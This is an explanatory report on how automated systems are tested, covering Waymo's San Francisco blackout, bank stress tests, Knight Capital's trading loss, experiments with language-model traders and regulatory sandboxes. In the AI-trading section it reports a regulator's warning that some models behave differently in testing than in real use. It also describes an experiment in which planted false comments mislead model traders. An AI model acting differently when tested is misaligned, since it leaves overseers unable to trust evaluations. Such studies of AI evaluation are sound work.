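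### How much a clean test proves

If a car fails in a proportion *p* of situations, its chance of completing *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with no failures is the *p* that makes this chance 5%, which is approximately 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 3,000 trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million such trials.

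That limit applies only to the kinds of situation in the sample, so three thousand crossings without an error at working traffic lights don't show how a robotaxi will handle lights that have lost power.

Random testing is also a slow way to find rare failures. The number of runs needed to see an event of probability *p* even once grows in proportion to 1/*p* (*Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork*, 2026). Importance sampling addresses this by testing dangerous situations more often than they occur in reality, then correcting for the difference. If a situation *x* has probability *p*(*x*) on real roads and *q*(*x*) in the test, each failure in that situation counts as *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) of a failure.

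In an invented example, another car cuts in dangerously on 1 real drive in 10,000. The testers make this happen on half of their 1,000 simulated drives, and the driverless car crashes on 20 of those 500. To correct for the extra cut-ins, they count each crash as 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, of a crash. The estimated crash rate is therefore 20 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or 4 in a million drives. Random testing would have needed about 250,000 drives to produce one crash.

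*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) applies this to traffic. At each moment, the method picks the nearby vehicle that poses the greatest threat and has it make dangerous moves more often. It weights each move by multiplying how often human drivers make it by how likely it is to end in a crash, so a manoeuvre that almost nobody attempts gets little weight.

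*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports a simulated test of a commercial self-driving truck. A vehicle merged into the truck's lane while errors in the sensor data distorted the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Two targeted search methods found failures, but plain random sampling found none. An engineer who had used only random sampling might have concluded that the truck was safe.

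Finding failures is easier than measuring how common they are. Reweighted estimates are right on average, but *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) points out that with few simulations it is hard to know how much to trust any one estimate. Reweighting also can't correct for situations the test never includes. A simulator with roads, vehicles and pedestrians but no remote staff will never show those staff falling behind, however the engineers choose their samples.

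### The afternoon and evening of 20 December

A fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E caused the blackout. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes, however, a car sends a request for a remote human assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. Three days after the blackout, Waymo said in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but that a spike in these requests had created a backlog.

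The times below come mainly from Waymo's January 2026 filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. The messages come from the *San Francisco Chronicle*'s reporting, carried by Mass Transit (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 12:00 | The first traffic lights go out. For several hours Waymo's cars have no notable trouble with them. |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts calling cars back because its own facilities have lost power. |
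| 16:00 | Waymo tells the *Chronicle* that it is still serving the city. |
| About 17:00 | Confirmation requests far exceed the usual number, and answers slow down. |
| 17:46 | Mayor Daniel Lurie texts Waymo's chief executive that a car is blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its taxi service and speeds up efforts to park or recall its cars. |
| 20:24 | The chief executive texts that all the locations the mayor reported are clear, and had been before 19:00. |

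The overload also affected Waymo's telephone line for emergency crews. The city's emergency department called it 31 times, according to The Voice of San Francisco, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) says in its summary of a March 2026 city hearing that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire.

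Waymo gave two reasons for not stopping sooner. Its protocol is to get passengers to their destinations, so it did not cancel trips already in progress, and PG&E had estimated that power would return sooner than it did. Both reasons are understandable, but as a result Waymo had hundreds of cars on the streets when the requests began to pile up.

### Counting the stalled cars

SFCTA and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both say that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but Waymo's filing shows that this was the number of stops, not cars. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops that met the Commission's definition, which requires that a car be unable to proceed without outside help for at least two minutes. If all 829 cars stalled, they averaged about two stops each.

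Waymo adds that some of these stops were unrelated to dark signals. A car might have been waiting behind a stationary vehicle or trying to merge into a jam. Even if all 1,593 stops had happened at dark signals, there would have been at most about 23 stops per 100 crossings. But the count excludes waits of less than two minutes, and it treats a two-minute stop the same as a two-hour one. The Commission asked how long the stops had lasted, but Waymo's answer gives no durations, and its representatives declined to give them at the hearing.

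The counts of cars that people had to move nearly agree. Waymo says over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, which leaves at most 63 that did not. The city's figure is at least 63. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that the company's roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and first responders moved two, which would make 64. One car may be in both groups, or one may not have met the Commission's definition. Some of the retrieved cars had parked out of the way of traffic.

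Waymo initially withheld the main figure, as Axios reported in *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). At a preliminary hearing on 9 January, the company claimed that the data were confidential. It released the figure three weeks later but reserved the right to withhold such data in future.

### What Waymo had tested beforehand

Waymo had clearly prepared for dark traffic lights, since its software had a rule for them. Waymo says its confirmation procedure dated from its early deployment and had worked in smaller outages. Its simulator could alter traffic lights, so engineers had probably simulated a single car at a dark junction many times, though Waymo has not said so.

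It is unknown whether Waymo had simulated a blackout across a third of a city. Neither its statement nor its filing mentions a simulation or rehearsal of an outage on that scale, or of a sudden rise in requests to the remote staff. The examples that Waymo published with its World Model show floods, fires and snow but no blackout. That is weak evidence, because companies pick such examples to be striking, and a queue of requests is not visually striking. Waymo called the event "a novel challenge" for its fleet, which suggests that it had not rehearsed such an event in full.

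Waymo says in both general accounts of its methods that there is no substitute for driving on real roads with nobody at the wheel, which means that simulation alone is not enough. The blackout supports that view, but the people who bore the consequences had not agreed to take part in a test.

### How a queue collapses

In a hypothetical example, a company has 1,000 cars and 50 remote assistants. Each car sends one help request an hour, which takes an assistant 2 minutes to answer. That makes 2,000 minutes of work an hour, enough to keep about 33 assistants busy, so the company has about 50% more assistants than it needs.

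Then the traffic lights fail, and each car would need 15 answers an hour to keep moving normally. At 2 minutes per answer, the 1,000 cars would need 30,000 minutes of help an hour, enough to keep 500 assistants busy. The company's 50 assistants can give only 25 answers a minute, or one per car every 40 minutes. In each 40-minute period, a car drives for 2 minutes, spends 2 minutes getting an answer, and waits for the other 36. At any moment, about 900 of the 1,000 cars are waiting.

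The assistants reach their limit when requests rise from 1 to 1.5 per car per hour. Below that level, most cars get an answer fairly quickly, so the company sees little sign of trouble until it is close to the limit. Something similar could explain why Waymo's cars coped for about five hours and then clogged junctions within an hour, although Waymo has not published how many requests the cars sent.

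Waymo told the hearing that it had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, for a national fleet of around 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. Whether that was too few depends on how often the cars normally need help and how long each answer takes. Waymo's Chinmay Jain said that the company analyses demand in detail and can add assistants as needed, but on 20 December it evidently added too few or added them too late.

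Hiring enough assistants to handle a fifteenfold surge in requests would mean paying hundreds of them to sit idle on ordinary days. The alternatives are to take cars off the road early or to have them send fewer requests. Waymo's main technical remedy was the second, which saves time but removes a human check.

The value of that check is unclear. In ordinary traffic, a confirmation that takes a few seconds is worthwhile even if the car is nearly always right. But when a car waits half an hour for an answer in the middle of a junction, the check can do more harm than the mistake it is meant to prevent. To set the threshold well, Waymo would need to know how often assistants had correctly told a car not to go when it would otherwise have gone. It has not published this. Waymo concedes in its filing that, without an expert review of each stop, nobody can be certain in every case that the car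 needed help.

### Failures that the whole fleet shares

Tests of one car at a time could not have revealed this problem, because a single car never has to queue for help. If it asks for help at a dark junction, an assistant answers promptly, the car proceeds and the test counts as a success. After 3,000 such successes, the 3/*n* rule would give a failure rate below 0.1%. But the rule assumes that trials are independent, and 829 cars in the same blackout share the same software, dark streets and assistants.

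For the same reason, the 7,000 crossings in San Francisco are closer to one test of how the fleet copes with a blackout than to 7,000 independent tests, and the fleet failed that one test.

The human backup had a similar weakness. Suppose a car is unsure at 1 junction in 100 and an assistant is too slow 1 time in 100. If the two problems are unrelated, a car gets stranded at only 1 junction in 10,000. But in a blackout, the cars' uncertainty slows the assistants, so the two problems occur together and cars get stranded far more often than that. Boeing similarly tested one effect of a faulty sensor without the alerts that would accompany it.

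Human drivers also caused jams that evening, and police had to direct traffic at some junctions. But the robotaxis shared a queue for remote help, so each request could delay the decisions of hundreds of other robotaxis across the city, whereas a human driver who hesitates at a dark signal has no such effect. Trading programs that follow similar rules have the same weakness, since they can all sell at the same moment.

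A useful test would simulate a blackout across a large part of the city, and include the whole fleet, its remote staff and its emergency telephone line. It would not need realistic images, since the queue calculation above needs only a few numbers. A crisis exercise with the real assistants and the city's dispatchers could then test things a calculation can't, such as whether a dispatcher can reach someone with the authority to pull cars off the streets. During the actual blackout, the mayor had to contact Waymo's chief executive directly.

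Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) quotes two academics who wanted regulators to require more of robotaxi companies. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University said that, given the response to the blackout, regulators should demand some proof that companies can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings of George Mason University, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, wanted regulators to ensure that companies have backup remote operations for a catastrophic failure. An earthquake would be a harder test than a blackout because it could damage roads and phone networks as well as traffic lights.

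### What Waymo and California changed

By the end of January, Waymo had set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that it can react sooner. It can also now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so they send fewer requests. At the hearing, its representatives apologised and described more training for emergency-line staff and a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first. They would not say how many people they had hired for surges. They also wouldn't commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" notices directly into Waymo's software, as the fire and emergency departments had recommended.

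California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, had already been preparing new rules. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced them on 28 April, and Digital Policy Alert dates the emergency provisions from 1 July. The main requirements relevant to a blackout are:

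- Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds.
- Local emergency officials can close an area to driverless cars, and companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes of the message.
- Remote staff must meet standards for qualifications and training.
- Companies must report when their cars become immobilised.
- The DMV can limit a company's fleet size, locations or speeds, or the weather in which it operates.

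The 30-second rule addresses the dispatcher's 53 minutes on hold. But as the DMV describes it, the rule applies to calls from emergency crews, not to the cars' own requests, which started the backlog. Ordering cars to leave an area also helps little if they are stuck in a jam.

The rules also require a safety case, which is a structured argument that the vehicles, software and operations are safe. Before a company can offer a commercial service with cars, it must also complete 50,000 miles of testing at each stage. If each mile is an independent trial, 50,000 miles without a failure show only that failures occur less than about once in 17,000 miles. Those miles would probably not include a city-wide blackout. The safety case is therefore the better place to demand evidence about shared failures, since it has to cover operations.

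### Later emergencies in 2026

On 1 March, the day before the hearing, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. On 4 July, three days after California's emergency provisions took effect, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco. The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* says that some ran out of power and that tow trucks had to remove them. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that the cars blocked traffic for hours. The traffic lights were working this time, and a long jam drains the battery of every car in it, so a remedy for blackouts would not have helped.

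Waymo's cars also had trouble with roadworks on freeways. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that Waymo stopped using freeways in May after cars drove into construction sites, recalled 3,800 vehicles in June and returned to freeways in July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered the same closed construction zone near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic, as The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways until it shows that it has fixed the problems. Nobody was hurt, but three cars made the same mistake in the same place, which is another example of a failure shared across a fleet. Any tests the repair passed before July did not cover enough of the conditions the cars would meet.

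Waymo handled a storm on 18 November somewhat better. It tracked the forecast, reduced its fleet in advance and paused its Bay Area service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. One car still blocked a flooded junction, and another broke down elsewhere. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) notes that Waymo had already recalled nearly 4,000 cars in May, after one drove into a flooded road in Texas. Taking cars off the road early limits the effects of any failure the cars share, even an unforeseen one, but it requires some warning, which is usually available for storms but not for substation fires or earthquakes.

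### The record in ordinary driving

Waymo's everyday safety record is much better than these incidents suggest. At the hearing, the company said its cars in San Francisco had 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers. In December 2025, it claimed a more than tenfold reduction in crashes with serious injuries across all its cities. These are the company's own comparisons, and Waymo says its published benchmarks cover surface streets, so they don't establish how safe the cars are on freeways.

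Independent reporting has reached similar conclusions. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found in federal data that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, although its crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars. A CNN investigation, summarised in Maxwell's *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (2026), concluded that the cars may reduce many of the risks of human driving while creating others, such as obstructing emergency crews.

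If the 88% figure is roughly right, keeping the cars off the road until they could handle every emergency would lead to more injuries than it prevented, unless such emergencies were frequent or very deadly. But Hatlestad (2026) reports in *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* that Mayor Lurie, once a champion of Waymo, has demanded "Prove it before you deploy it". Requiring Waymo to demonstrate a plan for a city-wide failure, and limiting its fleet size until it does, would meet much of that demand while keeping the everyday safety benefit.

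The crash figures also omit the harm caused by delays. If a stopped Waymo makes an ambulance 40 minutes late, that doesn't count as a crash, even if the patient dies. To weigh such delays against the crash figures, regulators would need to know how long each stopped car blocked the road and whom it delayed. Hatlestad notes that Waymo redacts the lengths and many of the locations of these stops from its regular reports to the state. The more than 200 million miles driven are strong evidence about ordinary streets, but very few of those miles were driven while much of a city had lost its traffic lights.

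## Bank stress tests, trading algorithms and regulators' sandboxes

Banks lend to one another, hold many of the same assets and depend on the same investors' confidence, so trouble at one can quickly spread. Financial regulators therefore test many banks against the same imagined crisis, and they often publish the results to reassure the public. They also require firms to test trading software before using it, and the Bank of England has begun to study what would happen if many AI traders reacted to a shock in the same way. In a regulatory sandbox, a firm tries a new product on real customers under supervision. All these practices can reveal faults, and published tests have changed how much people trust banks. But they provide very little evidence on whether users rely on automated systems in the right cases.

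### How a bank passes a stress test

A bank stress test is meant to show whether firms and whole sectors could withstand a severe scenario such as a financial crisis, according to the Bank of England's *Stress testing*. The regulator writes the scenario, for example a deep recession in which house prices fall by a fifth. The bank or the regulator then projects the bank's losses and income and works out how much capital would remain. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. Regulators usually express it as a share of risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count for more than safe ones.

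The result of a bank stress test depends at least as much on what the regulator puts into the scenario as on the arithmetic. Suppose a bank has €10 billion of capital and €100 billion of risk-weighted assets. In the scenario it loses €7 billion on loans and earns €3 billion, which leaves capital of €6 billion, or 6% of risk-weighted assets. If the pass mark is 5%, the bank passes. But it also owns €30 billion of government bonds, which the scenario leaves at full value. If they lost 15%, the bank would lose another €4.5 billion and finish at about 1.5%. Or the bank's lenders might refuse to renew their short-term loans, and it could then run out of cash with its capital still at 6%.

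### Two published tests

In early 2009, investors did not know which American banks could survive the financial crisis. Regulators tested the 19 largest and published results for each in May. Two years later, during the eurozone debt crisis, the European Banking Authority (EBA) published the results of a test of 90 banks.

| | US test, May 2009 | European test, July 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks tested | 19 | 90 |
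| Banks that needed more capital | 10 | 8 |
| Total shortfall | about $75 billion | about €2.5 billion |
| Who would fill a gap that investors would not | US Treasury, which had promised the money in advance | National governments, some of them in financial trouble |

Most of the American banks with a shortfall soon raised the money from investors. Ben Bernanke, then chair of the Federal Reserve, later called the test a turning point in the crisis.

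The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed the European test with a projected capital ratio of 10.4% after two bad years, more than twice the pass mark. Less than three months later it could no longer fund itself. Belgium bought Dexia's Belgian retail bank for €4 billion and agreed with France and Luxembourg to guarantee up to €90 billion of Dexia's borrowing.

As in the invented example, Dexia owned large amounts of bonds from troubled governments and had financed long-term lending with short-term loans. The EBA made banks write down the government bonds they held for trading, but most of those they meant to keep stayed close to full value. The pass mark was based on capital, so it couldn't show whether a bank's lenders would stop lending to it.

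In December 2011, the EBA calculated that European banks needed about €115 billion more capital, 46 times the July figure. The two totals are not directly comparable, because the second used a higher pass mark and valued government bonds at market prices. But investors were worried about market prices, so the second calculation came closer to addressing their concern.

### When a published test deserves the trust it creates

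A pass is informative only if a weak bank would probably have failed. Suppose 10 banks in 100 are weak. If all the strong banks and 8 of the weak ones pass, 8 of the 98 banks that pass are weak, or about 8%. An investor with no other information would have put the figure at 10% before the test, and so learns almost nothing from it. If only 2 of the weak banks pass, the share falls to 2 in 92, or about 2%. By this standard, the American test looks more informative than the European one, because it separated the banks into two groups of similar size, whereas 82 of 90 banks passed the European test in the middle of a crisis.

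The severity of the scenario doesn't explain the American success very well. Regulators assumed that unemployment would average 8.9% in 2009 in the bad case, and it averaged 9.3%. They also reduced some shortfalls after banks objected. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Citigroup's fell from about $35 billion to $5.5 billion. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York later found that investors had largely worked out which banks would need capital before the results appeared, but learned how much only from the results. The Treasury's promise meant that even a bad result would not ruin the bank.

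That promise makes the test's accuracy hard to judge. A bank can renew its loans if lenders trust it, so publishing a reassuring result helps make the result true. The survival of the American banks therefore doesn't prove that the regulators had estimated their losses correctly. Share prices had also begun to recover two months before the results, and the government was supporting the banks in several other ways.

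The same effect can't help a test that investors don't believe. Ireland's two largest banks had passed Europe's 2010 test four months before the country needed an international rescue, so investors had reason to doubt the 2011 results. The 2011 test was still useful to sceptics because the EBA published each bank's holdings of government bonds in detail, and analysts could mark those bonds down themselves. An investor who used this data could have had better calibrated trust than one who relied on the verdict of "pass". Regulators who want to earn trust would do well to publish enough for outsiders to repeat the calculation with a harsher assumption, and to arrange in advance who will pay if a bank fails.

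### What firms must test before an algorithm trades

A trading algorithm decides by itself when to buy or sell, at what price and in what quantity. Since January 2018, European Union rules have required investment firms to test an algorithm in a sandbox, away from live trading, before first using it and before any substantial update. The firm must check that the software communicates properly with the exchange, and that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways, works in stressed markets and does not contribute to disorderly trading.

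Other requirements apply once the algorithm is running:

- The firm must launch it cautiously, with limits on matters such as the number of products it trades and the size of its orders.
- Staff must monitor trading in real time, and automated alerts must reach them within five seconds of the relevant event.
- The firm must have a "kill" function that can immediately cancel all its outstanding orders.
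- Every year, the firm must test its systems with twice the highest volume of messages and trades of the previous six months.

The trading firm Knight Capital shows why testing the algorithm alone is not enough. On 1 August 2012, it lost more than $460 million because of a mistake in installing new software. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published its findings the following year:

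1. Knight wrote new code for its order router, the program that splits up customers' orders and sends them to exchanges. The new code reused a switch that had once activated an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never deleted it.
2. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the eighth.
3. When the market opened, the switch activated the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the other.
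4. Power Peg kept sending orders after customers' orders were complete. In 2005, Knight had moved the code that counted completed trades, and it had not retested Power Peg afterwards.

While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. The problem was a difference between the system Knight had tested and the one it ran. Even a perfect test of the new code would have missed this, because the new code was not at fault. Inspecting all eight servers would have revealed the difference in minutes, and sending a few small live orders through each might have done so too.

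The staff also had a warning before the market opened, when an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error involving Power Peg. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Once trading went wrong, the engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too, which added to the losses. The losses averaged about $10 million a minute. The engineers had misdiagnosed the problem under pressure, and a crisis exercise might have taught them to stop all orders before looking for the cause.

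The later European rules address much of this. Launch limits and a kill function would probably have made the loss far smaller, if someone had decided to use them. But each firm tests its own algorithm and cannot see how its competitors' algorithms will behave. Doubling the volume of trades tests whether the software can keep up, but it doesn't reveal whether 50 firms' programs will all sell when prices fall. This kind of fault appears only when many systems run together, as with the robotaxis that shared one queue for help.

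### The call for AI-specific tests

In a 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?*, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, raised the concern that AI agents, programs that can carry out a series of actions by themselves, could make markets more efficient in good times but brittle and highly correlated. According to Pound Sterling Live's *Unstoppable in a Crisis*, Hall wanted developers to train and test trading systems in sandboxes that contain many interacting agents.

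On 20 January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee said that regulators were failing to manage AI's risks to the financial system (Gerace, 2026, *BOE, FCA must stress-test AI risks to financial system, lawmakers say*). It asked the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct, to run AI-specific stress tests. The tests were meant to prepare firms for market shocks triggered by automated systems (BusinessWorld, *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say*).

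The Bank replied on 1 April with a letter from its deputy governor, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). Breeden rejected the committee's charge that the Bank was waiting to see what happened, and agreed that stress tests and scenario analysis were valuable. The letter described work on how AI investment could affect the economy, on AI scenarios for cyber and operational tests, and on simulations of "herding", in which AI traders act alike and make a crisis worse. Breeden did not promise the dedicated test of firms that the committee had requested. Bruce, reporting for Reuters, quoted the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, as pleased that the Bank was "grasping the nettle to some extent".

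The simulations became Project Logos, which the Bank runs with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks. BIS's *Project Logos* describes a simulated market in which language models act as portfolio managers alongside managers that follow fixed rules. The BIS plans to examine what makes the models' decisions more or less alike, whether the models amplify stress, and whether interventions could change their behaviour.

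No results had appeared by late November 2026, when Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) described the project as still under way. The Bank has made more progress on cyber risk. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank's 2027 operational resilience test will include threats from advanced AI. That test concerns cyber incidents and service disruption, so it won't show whether AI traders would sell together.

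### Asking firms what they would do

The Bank of England already uses its *System-wide exploratory scenario* to study how banks and other financial institutions, such as funds and insurers, could amplify a shock through their combined responses. An ordinary stress test examines each bank separately. In the first system-wide exercise, launched in 2023, participants read about a hypothetical crisis and told the Bank how it would affect them and what they would do. The Bank studied the combined answers and based a second round on the behaviour it had seen.

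The second round is necessary because no firm knows the others' plans. Suppose ten funds each decide to sell £2 billion of bonds, and each expects its sale to lower the price by 1%. If all ten sell, the price may fall by 10%. When they learn this, some will have to sell more to meet their obligations, while others may see a bargain and buy. The first exercise showed that some firms expected banks to lend them more in the crisis than the banks said they would.

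Two rounds can show which way the market is likely to move, but a real market reacts thousands of times a day. The answers are also statements of intent from people who have time to think and a reason to look prudent, because they know a regulator will read them. A trader who has just lost a tenth of a fund's value may not follow the risk department's plan. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, depositors asked to withdraw more than $40 billion in a day (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026, *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*), which a survey of them a month earlier would probably not have predicted.

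AI traders could remove part of this difficulty because a firm could run the actual agent in the simulation instead of describing what it would do. The agent would still have to behave in the test as it does in real trading. Breeden (2026) discussed how AI agents could affect financial stability in a speech at Sintra in June. The Business Times' *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* quotes the warning that some models behave differently in testing than in real life.

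The second exercise, on private markets, is due to conclude in 2027. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported in October that turmoil caused by AI was one option for the next exercise, but that the Bank had not decided. The current scenario includes a fall in the value of AI companies, which tests exposure to AI as an investment rather than the use of AI to make trades.

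### Experiments with AI traders

Researchers outside Project Logos have already run simulations, and their results seem to conflict. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) used four language models to repeat a 2009 experiment with 32 financial professionals. In the original experiment, the professionals traded an asset of uncertain value. Each received a private clue about the value and could see what earlier traders had done.

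| | Language models | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions based on the private clue | 61–97% | 46–51% |
| Decisions that ignored the clue because of earlier trades | 0–9% | about 20% |

The models copied others less than the professionals did, which could mean fewer price bubbles. But they relied too heavily on their own clues and gave too little weight to earlier trades, which contain useful information about what other people know. They were also sensitive to irrelevant details, and made very few rational decisions when red stood for good news and green for bad. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may behave differently.

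Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied a different kind of herding, in which traders who never observe one another can still make the same mistake because they think alike. The researchers gave seven language models 64 market scenarios, removed the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, and measured how similar the remaining behaviour was. More capable pairs of models behaved more alike, and whether the same company had built both made no significant difference.

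This similarity limits how much traders' errors cancel out in a crowd. Let σ² be the variance of one trader's remaining behaviour, ρ the average correlation between traders and *N* their number. The variance of the crowd's average is (1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ². Only the first term shrinks as the crowd grows. Ross and colleagues estimated σ² at 0.021 and the second term at 0.010, so ρ is a little under 0.5. The average of a hundred such traders would have a variance of about 0.0101, only slightly less than the 0.0105 for two completely independent traders.

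Similar thinking among AI traders helps a market when the information they share is right. In a simulated market where the true value jumped from 100 to 120 and then fell to 90, prices followed it more closely as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The researchers then gave every model eight false comments per round claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. With only language models trading, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline. The share of orders that pushed the price in the right direction fell from 100% to between 42% and 68%, depending on the model.

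The evidence that capability increases similarity is weaker than it appears from the statistics, because the 21 pairs came from only seven models and so were not independent observations. The misleading comments told the models to trade on the lower value, and people given unanimous false advice might have done no better. Each simulated market contained only one language model, whereas a real market would have other traders looking for bargains. Still, the experiment shows how a market could pass a test with accurate information and fail badly when every trader reads the same false report.

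Fu and colleagues simulated a bank run. In each run of the simulation, the same model played all 15 depositors, who decided over 12 rounds whether to withdraw their money. The bank would survive if enough of them stayed, but each withdrawal forced it to sell assets at a discount. Seven models were tested five times each, and the bank failed in 27 of the 35 runs (77%). When depositors could form coalitions and commit to staying, it failed in 26%. In a similar simulation, where lenders chose whether to renew a borrower's debt, 83% of runs without such agreements ended in failure.

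These rates are not forecasts for real banks, because the researchers deliberately chose conditions close to the point of collapse and no human group played the same game. The design may also turn mild worry into a run, because depositors stated a probability of withdrawing and the program drew the action at random. A depositor who gives a 10% chance in each of 12 rounds has about a 72% chance of withdrawing at least once. The comparison between simulations with and without coalitions is more reliable, since both used this procedure. It suggests that testers should examine the rules for how agents interact as well as the agents themselves.

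Simulated traders are also an uncertain substitute for people. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that language models relied more on an asset's underlying value and did not produce the large bubbles seen in human experiments. But *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) found classic human behavioural patterns among AI traders in a simulated auction. A regulator that used AI agents to play human investors could therefore get a calmer or wilder market depending on the set-up.

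None of these experiments included a person supervising the agent. In an October survey by the Bank and the FCA, summarised by Business Quarter, 80% of firms that completed the full questionnaire used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 46% used agents that acted within set restrictions, and only 2% had given agents broad autonomy. So for now, how people respond to a bad recommendation probably matters more than what an unsupervised agent would do.

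That may change. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading 'kill switches' to contain AI meltdowns* quotes Breeden's view that relying on a person to oversee every action is "unlikely to be realistic". The Bank is considering switches that would limit or halt trading across the whole market. Someone would still have to decide whether faulty AI was causing a fall in prices or the fall was justified. Regulators could rehearse that decision now by simulating both kinds of fall.

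### Sandboxes with real customers

The FCA opened its regulatory sandbox in 2016, and many other countries have copied it. When the FCA accepts a firm, it may grant a restricted licence, explain how its rules apply, or waive some of them. It also agrees safeguards for customers in advance. In its 2017 review, the FCA reported that about 90% of the firms that had completed tests in the first group were moving towards a wider launch.

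A high launch rate shows that the scheme helps firms reach the market, but not that its tests are good at finding faults, because a scheme that missed every fault could have an even higher rate. Acceptance into the sandbox may also create trust before a test has produced any results. Economists at the BIS found that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering the sandbox than comparable firms that had not entered. Investors may have valued the clearer legal position or taken the regulator's selection as a recommendation.

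In 2025, the FCA added AI Live Testing for firms that are ready to use an AI system with customers or in their operations. The first group included Monzo, NatWest and Santander. The regulator and a technical partner help firms decide how to evaluate and monitor their systems. Live testing is more useful than a computer simulation for studying reliance on AI, because real employees and customers see the output.

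The UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, launched a similar scheme for medical AI, the AI Airlock, in 2024. Developers work with regulators and the health service to determine what evidence a new kind of device needs. Products in the first phase included a tool that drafts summaries of radiology reports and a system that monitors how well AI performs in hospitals. A drafting tool might invent a finding or leave one out, so its safety depends on whether radiologists notice. The experiments with planted errors show how to measure that, but the Airlock does not routinely require developers to do so.

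### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox. Amendments agreed in May 2026 moved the deadline from August 2026 to 2 August 2027. A developer agrees a testing plan with the authority and at the end receives a report it can use as evidence that the product complies with the law. Developers who follow the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith avoid fines under the Act, but they remain liable for any harm they cause. The authority can stop a test if it finds a serious risk that the developer can't reduce.

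The Act also allows developers to test some high-risk systems in the real world outside a sandbox. These include systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The developer needs an approved plan. A test can normally last up to six months and be extended once for another six. Participants must usually give informed consent, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

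That last condition protects participants but may distort what the test shows about reliance. A loan officer who knows that the bank can undo any decision has less reason to check it carefully, though one who knows about the test may check more than usual.

The Act requires high-risk systems in general use to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the law names. Organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The 2026 amendments postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most listed uses, such as hiring and credit. For AI built into products with their own safety laws, such as lifts, the new date is 2 August 2028.

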